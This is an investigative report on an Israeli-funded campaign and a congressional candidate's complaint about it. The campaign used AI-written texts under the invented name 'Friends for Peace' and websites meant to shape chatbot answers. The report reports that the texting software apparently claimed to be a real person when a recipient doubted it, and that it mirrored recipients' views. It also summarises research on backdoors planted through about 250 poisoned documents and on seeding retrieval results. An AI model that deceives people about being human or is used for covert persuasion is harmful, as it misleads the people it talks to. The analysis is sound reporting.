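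He is referring to a 2025 study by Anthropic and others, which found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a model of any size they tested. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase that appears almost nowhere else. Changing what a model says about Gaza is a different task, because the model has also learned from a lot of other writing about Gaza. The study gives no reason to think that 250 articles, or 912 captures, would be enough to change those answers.

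Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, so a page in the archive may not have been used. To test whether a model had learned a known article, DFRLab gave a large model from Meta the opening and checked whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had captured at least 17 times. But DFRLab could recover nothing from another Russian propaganda site, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl had also saved several Chinese propaganda pages without their articles, because the text loaded only in a browser.

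The remaining evidence that the network got into the training of Gemini or Copilot comes from questions Drop Site News asked without a visible search. The results are suggestive, but a chatbot may search the web without showing it, and both chatbots are closely tied to search engines. DFRLab considers its completion method more reliable than questioning a chatbot, but even that method cannot reconstruct a model's training data. Inclusion in training is therefore possible but unproved, while the evidence for retrieval is direct.

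### Where such sites are likely to succeed

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, examined how often chatbots repeated Russian disinformation and cited the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating them from two cities and collecting 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Nearly all the references were in answers to very specific prompts about subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited propaganda mainly because they had little else to cite.

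If the same holds for Israel's sites, they should do best on questions that few others have written about, which may well include the benefits of technological cooperation with Israel. They should do less well on whether Israel has committed war crimes in Gaza, because news organisations, courts and human rights groups have all written about that at length. This is only an inference, because the study concerned false claims and most of what Allyvia publishes is opinion.

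In August 2026, after the primary, a second Israeli project, Piro's Hanover Institute for Public Policy, began publishing reports on harder questions, with titles such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The institute has no named staff and apparently no legal existence. The Guardian counted 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reported that a detection tool classified three of them as entirely AI-written, apart from the bibliographies, and that the site had a file meant to help language models read it. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, said the firm's job was to put "accurate, sourced facts" on the public record.

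CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity had cited Hanover's reports in answers about Gaza and antisemitism. So Israel's material could reach answers even on heavily covered subjects, at least for a time. But Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) reports that when Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions, none used Hanover. The Jerusalem Post, however, found that Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover.

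Results like these can change overnight for reasons unrelated to Israel. Lawfare reports that in September 2025 the share of ChatGPT's citations that went to the discussion site Reddit fell from roughly 10 per cent to around 2 per cent, with no public explanation. Publicity can also change the answers. After journalists wrote about Hanover, ChatGPT still gave The Guardian links to four of the institute's reports, but added a warning about who funded it.

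### Arizona and the websites

None of the published descriptions of Clock Tower X's sites mentions Arizona, Stanton or Newkirk. The sites cover Gaza, Iran, Israel's alliance with the United States and media treatment of Israel. They have published hundreds of pages, so a stray reference is possible, but no one has reported one.

A website is also a poor tool for reaching one congressional district. Drop Site News asked Perplexity about military cooperation, which was close to what divided the two candidates. A voter in Tempe who asked the same question might have received the same answer, but so might a voter in any other state. According to news reports, Newkirk's complaint was about the text messages, which went to particular phone numbers that someone had to choose.

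## How the AI text conversations worked

The fullest published conversation with Friends for Peace began on the evening of 7 January 2026, when Jessica, a mother in Alabama, got a text message. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* quotes parts of the conversation, along with messages other Americans received. These messages are from the campaign's first months, about half a year before Newkirk's complaint.

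### "John" and Jessica

The text began "Hi, this is John with Friends for Peace". John said the group was gathering views on Israel and asked whether Jessica had a moment to chat. The message ended with "Stop2End", an opt-out instruction.

Most people would take the exchange for a survey. Jessica, who describes her views as "America First" and is sceptical of the relationship with Israel, wondered whether she would regret answering. John reassured her and offered a "listening ear".

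Over the next three days, John argued in favor of the relationship between the US and Israel, telling Jessica it was about "mutual benefit and shared interests". The argument suits someone who judges foreign policy by what America gets out of it, but the system may not have chosen it for her. Clock Tower X makes much the same argument to everyone on its Allyvia site.

Jessica's next answer clearly did affect what she received. When she said she got a lot of her news from X (formerly Twitter), John replied that networks of accounts were posing as civilians in Gaza and that much of their content was fake. "Always check your sources before believing anything," he wrote, and sent her a YouTube video from a channel called Allies for Peace.

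The video describes "Bombs, starvation, collapsed buildings" as "all fabricated content". This is false as a description of the war, because satellite images show ruined buildings across much of Gaza. The claim may be true if it refers only to posts by certain fake accounts.

The published parts of the conversation don't mention a candidate, an election or Israel's money. Jessica might have found out about the money by following the link. Clock Tower X had created the channel, and the channel's first video ends with a notice that the firm distributed it for Israel.

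Other conversations were similar. "Matt" asked Chantel, a Christian who is also sceptical of Israel, where she got her information about Gaza, a question that recurs in the messages Responsible Statecraft collected. She named the public broadcaster PBS and The Guardian, and told Matt how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her opinions. Anyone trying to change a person's mind can use the answer to decide which source to cast doubt on. When a man named Nate demanded to know where "Tom" got his own information, Tom sent him to Allyvia.

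"Sara" sent another recipient a video called "Tunnels", an edited clip from Joe Rogan's podcast. In it the British commentator Douglas Murray says that anyone who goes into a hospital in Gaza knows there will be grenades or tunnel entrances. This video has more evidence to support it than the other one. Clock Tower X (2026), in a filing of 2 June, included a copy of the Allies for Peace page on the video site Rumble. Images on the page reproduce a New York Times headline about a tunnel beneath a hospital in southern Gaza, but one tunnel doesn't justify a claim about hospitals in general.

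Few people seem to have come across the videos on their own. The Rumble page had seven followers, and its videos had at most a couple of dozen views each. On YouTube, many of the comments under "Tunnels" were from people who had received the link by text. The most popular comment called the message a "scam text".

The software also repeated people's views back to them. Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist who received a text in June, noticed this at once. Ynet reported that she told The Wall Street Journal the conversation felt circular because the sender rephrased everything she said and sent it back. The published extracts from Jessica's conversation don't include an example. Counsellors and door-to-door canvassers also restate people's views to show that they are listening, but the repetition made Surdut suspicious. She told the sender that she didn't think he was a real person, and "he tried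 to persuade me to think that he was".

### From the phone list to the next message

Neither SparkFire nor Clock Tower X has published the instructions given to the software or the list of phone numbers it contacted. Outsiders have had to work out how the system worked from the messages, SparkFire's description of its product and a few remarks by Parscale.

The least certain part is where the phone numbers came from. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, suggested to Responsible Statecraft that the campaign could be buying lists from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers, often sorted by their interests or beliefs. This is plausible, since businesses and political campaigns routinely buy such lists. According to an account of the Journal's investigation, when recipients asked how the sender had found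 them, the system replied that their numbers came from publicly available sources.

Some people may have provided their phone numbers voluntarily. The June filing also contains a sign-up page for Allies for Peace, which praises President Trump's leadership in the Middle East and offers "news and updates". Visitors have to enter a name, an email address and a phone number. The page carries the FARA label, so anyone who signed up there could have learned who was collecting their information. These sign-ups can't explain most of the texts that reporters have described, because the recipients had no idea who was contacting them or why.

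How the messages were sent is better documented. Responsible Statecraft collected dozens of messages from several states, and they came from only four numbers. Every number it identified used Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), which lets a computer send calls and texts over the internet. Responsible Statecraft cites a Georgetown Law brief which notes that scammers often use VoIP to send texts in bulk. Many ordinary businesses do too, so using VoIP is not evidence of wrongdoing. Recipients can tell little about a sender's location from a VoIP number.

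The system could have used a language model to write each reply, or it could have worked out roughly what the person had said and picked a suitable reply from a prewritten list. Iorio saw signs of a mixture of the two. In some conversations, the reply summarized the recipient's last message, then added what looked like a question or comment from a prepared list. She thought this might be "a somewhat rudimentary chatbot".

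Such a mixture would suit a client with a message to deliver, because the summary makes the reply seem personal while the prepared part lets the client control the arguments and links. But Iorio could not rule out that people were running the chats and using software to choose or draft their replies. She was sure only that the messages were "automated or prescripted in some way". The Journal later established that artificial intelligence was writing them, but not how much of each message was new.

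SparkFire calls its main service the flywheel. According to The Intercept, the software sends people personalised messages and then analyses the conversations. SparkFire stores the results and uses them to target further messages at the same people.

A record of Jessica's conversation might therefore show that she puts America first, gets her news from X and has doubts about the alliance. The product is meant to work so that a message some weeks later could start from any of these details. Jessica's exchange confirms part of this, since her remark about X led straight to a warning about X. No recipient quoted by Responsible Statecraft or Ynet described a later conversation that built on an earlier one.

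Some of what people wrote also went back to Israel. Parscale told the Journal that one aim was "to understand the biggest concerns people have about Israel and fight them", and to report the responses to the Israeli government. Clock Tower X's contract required a monthly "audience segmentation and sentiment analysis", which divides the public into groups and measures what each one thinks. Responsible Statecraft suggested the texts could be a way to meet this requirement.

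Neither Parscale's remark nor the contract makes clear whether Israel receives totals or individual conversations. If it receives only totals, the practice is close to ordinary opinion research. Receiving individual conversations would be more serious, because Chantel and others told a stranger about their families and politics without knowing that a foreign government was paying for the conversation.

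SparkFire's records could also be used to check much of Newkirk's complaint. If the company stores conversations as The Intercept describes, it should be able to tell how many people in his district it texted, when, and whether the rate rose before the primary.

### Tracing the texts to Israel

Responsible Statecraft connected the texts with Clock Tower X before anyone had reported SparkFire's part in them. It noticed that messages from different numbers, under different names, kept linking to Allies for Peace and Allyvia, which both carry disclosures that Clock Tower X made them for Israel. The timing also fitted, since Clock Tower X created the Allies for Peace channel in late October 2025 and its first video appeared two weeks before the mass texting began.

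In one conversation that Responsible Statecraft reviewed, the sender acknowledged being "supported by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". The links alone would not prove who sent the messages, since anybody can share a public video. Chatbots sometimes invent things, so the admission deserves some caution, but it gives the firm's full legal name in wording very close to that of the FARA label. A model would be unlikely to produce that by chance. Most likely, someone had included the sentence in its instructions.

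The Intercept used payments listed in Clock Tower X's disclosures to identify SparkFire as the company that ran the conversations. The Journal's total of $6.5 million by mid-May probably comes from a supplemental statement, the periodic report in which a foreign agent accounts for its income and spending. The U.S. Department of Justice lists one from Clock Tower X dated 18 May.

The name Friends for Peace also appears in Clock Tower X's own filings. On 26 March 2026 the firm filed copies of several of its web pages with the Justice Department, including Fact Signal's *A Palestinian Pattern of Backing the Wrong Side* (2026), which argues that Palestinian leaders have repeatedly sided with the enemies of other Arabs, from Saddam Hussein to the government of Iran. The page's footer contains the words "Friends for Peace" beside "About Factsignal" and "Quick Links". It also has the FARA label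 and links to eight other sites in the network, including Allyvia, Paxpoint and Justorium.

"Friends for Peace" appears to be the heading for the list of sites, which would make it a brand name for the whole network. Even if it isn't the heading, Clock Tower X was using the name on a labelled website in the same months that people were receiving texts from Friends for Peace. Clock Tower X filed the page almost four months before the Journal published its investigation.

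The footer also has a link marked "Mobile T&C", and three of the other sites in the filing have similar links. These presumably lead to terms and conditions for text messages, which a website would have little reason to post unless its owner planned to send some. Paxpoint's page also has a telephone link with the placeholder number 123-456-7890.

The admission, the payments and the footer leave little doubt that Clock Tower X was behind the texts. In its June 2026 agreement with Havas, Clock Tower X promises "strategic communications, planning, and media services" for Israel's nationwide campaign but does not mention text messages.

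Less is known about the Israeli side of the arrangement. Responsible Statecraft reported that Parscale's work was part of an Israeli government effort called "project 545", and that his contact was Eran Shayovich, chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry. Shayovich had written on LinkedIn that earlier attempts at public diplomacy had not been very successful, but that in the past year "we began to fight back seriously". He was writing about the project as a whole, and nothing in his post indicates that he or anyone else in the ministry approved the wording of the texts or chose their recipients.

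### Names, numbers and places

When the texts started in November 2025, the senders called their group Partners in Peace. That name already belonged to a partnership between the Nobel Peace Center and the National Collegiate Honors Council, an American body for university honours programmes. Recipients began phoning the council, which had to explain that it was not involved. In mid-December the senders changed their group's name to Friends for Peace.

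No one has explained the name change. Confusion with the council would have been a good reason for it, but so would avoiding attention, and in one conversation the sender admitted that the campaign would "use different names". Counting only the texts from Friends for Peace therefore leaves out the earliest ones.

Reports of the campaign's size all come from the Journal. Ynet's summary refers to millions of text messages, while Calcalist's *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* refers to millions of Americans receiving them. WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), introducing an interview with Journal reporter Maggie Severns, refers to millions of phones.

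These claims differ slightly because a conversation like Jessica's contains many messages, so a million texts need not have reached a million people. But most people never answer an unexpected political text, so first messages probably outnumber all the rest in a campaign like this, and the number of recipients may well be in the millions. None of these reports breaks the figure down by state or congressional district.

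Responsible Statecraft documented texts in California, Florida, Texas and Wisconsin, some of them in Spanish, and interviewed a student in Indiana. It did not mention Arizona, but it had only a few dozen examples and did not claim to have identified every state where people received the texts. Newkirk's texts show that the campaign reached at least one Arizona resident. They can't show that it singled out his district, especially since the other known recipients lived far apart.

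Many of the people who spoke to Responsible Statecraft were sceptical of Israel. The campaign may have been looking for sceptics, which would be a sensible use of a data broker's list, but the pattern could just as easily be due to chance. More than half of American adults had an unfavourable view of Israel by then, so even a random list would have contained plenty of sceptics. People who dislike Israel's policies are also more likely to complain to a journalist about a text defending those policies.

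The known recipients don't have much else in common. They include a Christian who follows public broadcasting, an America First mother, a Jewish artist and a socialist running for Congress. Although Parscale's contract focused on young people, whoever assembled the phone list seems to have included a wider range of people. That makes it less surprising that Democrats in Arizona received the texts, and it weakens the inference that every recipient was deliberately targeted.

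### The contractors' replies

Parscale did not answer Responsible Statecraft's questions about the texts, and neither he nor SparkFire responded to The Intercept. Both replied to the Journal in July.

A SparkFire spokesperson told the newspaper that "human team members are involved throughout the conversation process" and deal directly with recipients. This may well be true, and could mean that an employee writes the opening message, watches conversations as they happen and takes over when one goes wrong. But the spokesperson did not say how many messages people write or check, so software could write nearly all of them.

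The size of the campaign suggests that software drafts most of the replies. If two million people received a text and only one in twenty answered, SparkFire would have had 100,000 conversations to keep up. A large staff could manage that with software drafting the replies, but would struggle to type each one.

SparkFire's statement leaves open whether an employee or software was texting Surdut when she said she didn't believe "John" was real. The reply insisting that he was real would be true if an employee wrote it, even if his name wasn't John, but false if software generated it. Surdut said she would not want such a conversation with artificial intelligence even for a cause she believed in.

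When the Journal asked Parscale whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, he only asked what would count as one. His question was reasonable, since companies and governments often run campaigns under invented names, and a campaign does not have to be a registered charity. But a message from "John with Friends for Peace" suggests a group that people can join, or at least look up. Surdut looked for a website and found none, which made her more suspicious. Lachlan, the student in Indiana, came closer to the truth than the introduction did when he thought he might be texting with "some Israeli guy".

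### AI texting by American campaigns

Israel's contractors were using a method that American candidates could also buy. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes several companies that sold it in 2026. Convos had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of more than a hundred in 2026. Vector Political had sent two and a half million texts that year. If Friends for Peace reached millions of people, its operation was at least as large as that of an entire company in this business.

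Convos advises its clients to write a sentence, introduce themselves and then ask a question, which is almost exactly how John approached Jessica. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the software answers within 30 seconds in any language. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company's technology chief, Andrew Missey, contrasts this approach with the usual campaign text, a "big block of information followed by a link". The companies also keep voters' answers, and NPR reports that campaigns use them to shape later messages, as SparkFire's flywheel is supposed to do.

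A person almost always writes the first message, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use the technology. The software takes over when the voter replies. If SparkFire works the same way, its claim that people are involved would be accurate, but most of its competitors could accurately make the same claim.

The companies advertise these products openly. On 23 June 2026, the day before early voting began in Arizona, Subtext (2026) and its partner aKillion announced one called IONCandidate, designed for political campaigns. They argued that older texting tools "were built for broadcast, not dialogue". But Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that candidates don't like to reveal that they use AI texting, partly to keep an advantage over their rivals and partly because they don't know how the public will react.

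American campaigns are not always frank about using AI. The important difference from Friends for Peace is that campaign texts normally come in the name of a candidate whom the voter can identify and vote against. A person who argues with a candidate's chatbot knows which side it is on, whereas Jessica thought she was giving her opinion to a peace group.

California and North Dakota had begun to require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they were dealing with a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule.

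Several people in the texting business think disclosing the use of AI is not enough. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, accepts AI as a tool for analysing data or guiding volunteers, but told NPR that he did not think it was ethical to let it talk to voters. He thinks a warning would make the practice "a lot better", but that it would still defeat the original purpose of this kind of texting, in which volunteers talked to voters themselves. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive groups, worries that a chatbot may give false information, or that a mischievous voter may get it to write something horrible in the candidate's name.

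Both men sell older kinds of texting and would lose business if AI replaced those services. Their objections are still reasonable, and Rifkin's applies more strongly to Friends for Peace, because no such group exists. A candidate has to answer for an embarrassing chatbot, but recipients who got a false answer from Friends for Peace had no office to call and no identifiable person to hold responsible.

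Experts interviewed by NPR said Republicans have adopted the technology faster than Democrats. Candidates in a Democratic primary would therefore probably use it somewhat less, though not avoid it entirely, and an outside group was also sending texts in support of Stanton. A Tempe voter who remembered getting a strange political text that summer could not safely assume that Israel had paid for it. The group's name, the questions about Israel and the links to Clock Tower X's websites are better evidence, so screenshots of the messages are more useful to an investigator than voters' recollections.

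## The complaint to the attorney general, June to December 2026

Newkirk probably took his complaint to the attorney general's office no later than Friday 12 June 2026, though no published account gives the exact day. He said in his video that he had "just dropped off an official complaint," and Raw Story reported on Sunday 14 June that he had filed it recently. A 12 June Axios profile of the race doesn't mention the complaint, perhaps because he had only just filed it. Early voting was less than two weeks away.

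The complaint does not appear to be public. Press accounts quote Newkirk's video and interviews but not the complaint, so it is unclear which law he cited, whether he attached screenshots, or whether he named anyone else who received the texts.

In the video he asked Mayes to investigate and "to make sure this is not going to influence our election here". The second request was much harder to meet, because investigators would have needed records from companies outside Arizona (Clock Tower X has its address in Medina, Ohio) and voters would have their ballots within days.

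Most of what Newkirk said about the source of the texts was already public. Responsible Statecraft had linked them to Clock Tower X months earlier. In April, Axios mentioned that Parscale's team was running a text messaging campaign for Israel, and The Intercept named SparkFire on 28 May. Newkirk added that the texts were reaching voters in his district and called them election interference.

### Testing the allegation

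The allegation, as Newkirk and the press have presented it, combines five claims: that Israel paid for the texts, that AI wrote them, that voters in the district received them, that the senders chose the district because of its primary, and that they meant to help Stanton.

Newkirk was right that Israel paid, as Clock Tower X's filings and the sender's admission show. He was less exact about two details, neither of which changes who was responsible. He said that Parscale "is the one who is sending these texts", although Clock Tower X paid SparkFire to run the conversations. In July, according to JTA, Newkirk pointed to "a $45 million text message campaign", but that is roughly the reported value of Clock Tower X's entire contract.

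He was also right about AI, with the qualification that SparkFire says its employees take part in the conversations.

The only public evidence that voters in the district received the texts is Newkirk's word. He told Dayen in July that "I and others" had started getting them several weeks before. No one has published a screenshot from the district or named another recipient there. Still, his description matches the texts sent to people in other states, including the name Friends for Peace and the opening request for a minute to talk. A campaign that reached millions of Americans would almost certainly have reached some of his neighbours too, so there is little reason to doubt him.

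The claim that someone picked the district because of its primary has no such support. In June, Newkirk spoke of "the state of Israel's election interference in our primary election" as a fact. In remarks JTA quoted in July, he more cautiously suggested that the senders "may be targeting" places where AIPAC was more invested "or where these issues are more at stake". Zeteo also reported before the vote that he was accusing Israel of interfering in his election, so he had not dropped the stronger claim altogether.

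The July wording is closer to what the evidence supports, but the part about AIPAC does not fit his own district well. AIPAC had given Stanton little of its own money, and the super PAC that supported him was not AIPAC's. AIPAC's super PAC spent $1.2 million on a single special election for a California House seat that August, according to KQED's *Aisha Wahab to File FEC Complaint Over Alleged Election Interference*. If Israel was choosing races based on AIPAC's spending, Arizona's 4th District should have been a low priority.

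The district does fit the other half of his remark, because Newkirk had made Gaza a central issue there. But candidates in many other places had done the same. By late May, the tracking firm AdImpact had counted more than two dozen campaign advertisements that year focusing on Israel, Gaza or Palestinians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Massie’s ‘Tel Aviv’ remark is the latest midterm flare-up over Israel*, first published by The New York Times. Any large nationwide campaign about Israel would have overlapped with some of those races.

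Newkirk implied, more than he stated, that the texts were a way of helping Stanton. In the video, he went straight from discussing the texts to discussing AIPAC's support for Stanton. In his published remarks, he did not accuse Stanton of arranging the texts or knowing about them, and none of the published text messages mentions either candidate.

Israel had a plausible motive, because Newkirk wanted an arms embargo and Stanton did not. Parscale's team had less of one. Calcalist describes the wider effort as aimed particularly at younger conservatives and Trump supporters. Parscale had spent years working to elect Republicans, and whoever won the primary would face a Republican, Zuhdi Jasser, in November. He could still have interfered in the primary for a client, but there is no evidence that the client asked him to.

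Newkirk gave his most defensible account of the texts when he told Dayen that Israel was "intervening in our politics to mold public opinion". Parscale's firm had a contract that required it to change American opinion of Israel, though he might object to the word "intervening".

### What a nationwide campaign would look like from Tempe

Suppose that SparkFire texted two million people, which is at the low end of "millions", and that it chose them at random. The country's 435 congressional districts have roughly equal populations, so the average district would have about 4,600 recipients:

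2,000,000 ÷ 435 ≈ 4,600

That is about one adult in 130. A candidate in touch with a thousand supporters could expect seven or eight of them to have received a text. Well over a thousand people run for the House in an election year, so several candidates would probably receive one too, and a candidate campaigning against aid to Israel would be the most likely to complain. Everything Newkirk has described in public could have happened without a targeted list.

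The texts could easily have felt like an attempt to interfere, because they asked about the subject that most sharply divided the two candidates just as voters were starting to pay attention to the primary. Someone in a district with no contest would be more likely to delete the same message and forget it. This could also explain Newkirk's impression that the texts turned up more often in primaries where Israel was an issue, since people there had a reason to notice them and a candidate to tell.

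The number of texts may also have really increased. Clock Tower X's monthly fee tripled in April, and if some of the extra money went to SparkFire, people across the country would have received more texts during the primary season. Voters in Tempe would have seen the increase before their own election, with no way of knowing that people in Alabama were also getting more texts.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish a nationwide campaign from one aimed at this primary:

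| Evidence | Nationwide campaign | Campaign aimed at this primary |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per person | Similar in Arizona's other districts | Much higher in the 4th District |
| Timing | No local change around the vote | A rise before early voting and a drop after 21 July |
| Recipients' party | A third or more registered Republicans | Few registered Republicans |
| Wording | The same as in other states | References to the vote, the candidates or local issues |

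The number of texts in Stanton's district can usefully be compared with the number in the districts of Arizona's other two Democratic House members, who had no primary opponents. The news site Jewish Insider reported that one of them, Yassamin Ansari, was running unopposed in the 3rd District, which is also in Phoenix. If her constituents received as many texts as Stanton's did, his primary was probably not the reason for them.

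A higher number of texts in the 4th District could have an explanation unrelated to Stanton. Arizona State University, one of the largest universities in the country, has its main campus in Tempe. Clock Tower X's contract mostly emphasized Generation Z, so a list of young people could have brought an unusual number of texts to the district. The dates of the texts would help test this explanation, because an interest in students would not account for a sudden drop after 21 July.

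The recipients' party registration may be the best test of the sender's aim. Registered Republicans make up 32 per cent of the district's registered voters but cannot vote in Arizona's Democratic primary, so a sender who cared only about that contest would leave them out. If they made up 32 per cent or more of the recipients, the texts would be very hard to explain as an attempt to help Stanton beat Newkirk.

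The wording is the only one of these with any public evidence. That evidence suggests a nationwide script, because the texts Newkirk describes opened much as Jessica's did in Alabama. But a sender could use a national script with a local list of recipients, so similar wording doesn't rule out targeting.

SparkFire's recipient list and sending records, if it kept them, would do much to settle the question. Instructions from Havas or the Israeli government about where to send the texts would be stronger evidence, because they would show intent. Newkirk's campaign could have collected dated screenshots from voters, which would have confirmed that the texts arrived and what they contained. Screenshots from his own supporters could not show that the district received more than its share of the texts, because no one was making the same effort to collect them in the neighboring district.

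### The replies

As of early December 2026, there is no known public response from Mayes to the complaint. Her office did not answer when *The American Prospect* asked about the complaint's status in July. The office's *Press Releases* page lists ten announcements between 29 October and 2 December, none of them about Newkirk's complaint.

The office may have rejected the complaint, referred it to another agency, begun an investigation without announcing it, or done nothing. Prosecutors often keep quiet about a case until they bring charges or reach a settlement, and they have particular reason to be careful just before an election. If Mayes had announced in June that she was investigating foreign interference in the primary, she could have affected the result, probably in Newkirk's favor.

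Stanton does not appear to have commented on the complaint either. Newkirk found him at a health care event and, by his own account, asked him about health care in Gaza and whether he would renounce AIPAC's money, end military support for Israel and denounce election interference. "He didn't answer and was hustled out of the room," Newkirk told Dayen. Because Newkirk raised all of this at once, it is hard to tell from Stanton's silence what he thought of the texts.

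A debate would have been a better place to question Stanton, but Newkirk accused him of refusing to debate. Stanton's campaign told Axios that he had missed one because he was visiting an immigration detention centre in Texas and campaigning in Tucson for another Democrat. It also left several questions from Dayen unanswered, which Dayen does not list.

Clock Tower X and SparkFire have defended the texts in general terms, but neither seems to have said anything about Newkirk or Arizona. Israel's Foreign Ministry did not respond to Axios in April, before the complaint, and Ynet reports that it did not respond to The Wall Street Journal's requests for an interview in July. There is no sign that a reporter asked the contractors directly whether anyone had selected recipients by congressional district. A denial would have answered the most serious part of the allegation and, if true, would have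 been easy to give.

### Mayes and other cases involving AI

Mayes has previously announced an AI investigation as soon as it opened. On 15 January 2026, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office, she opened one into Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X. Users had reportedly been generating sexual images of people without their consent, as well as images of child sexual abuse. In the office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, she said the office would determine whether anyone had broken Arizona law and asked people who believed they were victims to come forward.

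An early announcement was easier to justify in the Grok case. The reported harm was grave and possibly criminal, Mayes needed victims to identify themselves, and she was responding to widespread reporting about a company. Newkirk was a candidate who stood to gain from an investigation, and the messages in the complaint may have been lawful.

Of everything in the Grok announcement, the appeal to victims would have been most useful in Newkirk's case. Mayes could have asked Arizonans to send any texts they had received from Friends for Peace, with dates and ZIP codes, without accusing anyone of trying to influence the primary. A statewide appeal would also have avoided the bias in screenshots collected by one campaign.

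Mayes had dealt with AI messages in an election before. During New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, automated calls used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Mayes and other attorneys general sent a warning letter to a company they believed was involved, and she called the practice "beyond unacceptable" in her office's *Attorney General Mayes Issues Bipartisan Warning to Suspected Election Scam AI Robocallers*.

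That case was much more clearly about an election, because the callers impersonated a candidate and tried to keep people from voting. The published Friends for Peace texts do neither, although "John" and "Sara" may have been made up, as the voice on the calls was. A letter asking SparkFire whether it had texted Arizona voters, and under what name, would have been a modest step by comparison. It is not publicly known whether Mayes sent one.

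### The worry about old accusations

Talk of a foreign government secretly steering an election can echo the old slander that Jews use money and hidden influence to control other countries' politics. Several Jewish leaders told The New York Times in May that candidates were blurring the line between criticism of Israel and such ideas, and the Holocaust scholar Deborah Lipstadt called it "the mainstreaming and normalizing of antisemitism". The same dispute arose in another race in Arizona's July primary. Jewish Insider's *Alma Hernandez sounds alarm over antisemitism in her Arizona Senate race* (2026) reports that Hernandez, a Jewish state representative from Tucson, accused her opponent, Rocque Perez, of antisemitism after he portrayed her as influenced by "overseas interests". Newkirk can reply that he named a government, a contractor and a published contract, and that he took care to distinguish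 Israel from AIPAC. This is a good defense of his claim that Israel paid for the texts, but a less complete one of his claim that Israel was targeting his primary. The contract does not show such targeting, and the worry about antisemitism is strongest when a story about a hidden plan is unproven. No one appears to have accused Newkirk of antisemitism over the complaint. JTA's account of the race contains no such charge, and it quotes a statement he made after two Israeli embassy staff members were killed in Washington in 2025, in which he said he stood with his "beloved Jewish siblings against the scourge of antisemitism".

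### A different complaint in California

That August, Aisha Wahab, another Democrat who opposed AIPAC's spending, said she would complain to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, about a surge of suspicious social media accounts. Wahab, a California state senator, was running in a special election for the House seat that Eric Swalwell had left. According to KQED, many of the accounts had "one friend and three posts" and no connection with the district. Her campaign said the accounts were spreading falsehoods, including a claim that she had assaulted a former employee.

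The posts Wahab objected to attacked a named candidate during an election, so they were obviously connected to the contest. But she could not say who was behind them and did not blame any particular group. Newkirk could name the sender and the government that paid, but he had no message that mentioned his election.

The FEC suited her complaint because she wanted to find out whether someone was paying for an organised effort that federal law required them to report. Her campaign was also preparing to ask Meta to analyse the accounts, since the company has information about who controls them that a candidate lacks. In Newkirk's case, SparkFire would be the company to ask.

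It is unclear whether Wahab filed the complaint. Her opponent, Melissa Hernandez, said bots were also attacking her own campaign and suggested that Wahab's wealthy donors were behind them.

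## Whether the messages broke election law

The Friends for Peace texts that reporters have published probably did not break the federal ban on foreign spending in elections. Even proof that Israel chose the 4th District because of its primary might not change this. A federal court has interpreted the ban as depending largely on whether a message contains a call to vote for or against a candidate, and none of the published texts mentions a candidate.

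### The federal ban

Section 30121 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, bars foreign nationals from giving money or anything else of value in connection with a federal, state or local election, or to a political party. They also may not make an "expenditure", a payment for the purpose of influencing an election, or pay for an "electioneering communication", a type of broadcast advertisement. Anyone who solicits or accepts a forbidden gift also breaks the law.

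The ban applies to the State of Israel because the section takes part of its definition of "foreign national" from FARA, which counts a foreign government as a "foreign principal". The ban also covers individuals who are neither Americans nor permanent residents.

Israel could not avoid the ban by paying through Havas and Clock Tower X, because it covers spending done "directly or indirectly". Clock Tower X and SparkFire are American companies, so they are not foreign nationals. However, the FEC regulation *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals* also bars anyone from knowingly giving "substantial assistance" to a foreign national's forbidden spending. Writing and sending unlawful texts for Israel would be an obvious example.

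The same regulation bars foreign nationals from making any "disbursement in connection with" an election. A disbursement can be almost any payment, so this wording seems broader than the statute's. It might well cover paying for texts about Israel that reached Tempe a few weeks before a primary in which Israel was an issue. But a lawyer making that argument would have to address a 2011 court ruling that interpreted the ban much more narrowly.

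### How *Bluman* left issue messages outside the ban

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, wanted to give money to three candidates and hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama's re-election. Asenath Steiman, a hospital doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to Republicans. Both were in the United States on temporary visas, so the ban applied to them. They sued the FEC, arguing that the First Amendment protected what they wanted to do.

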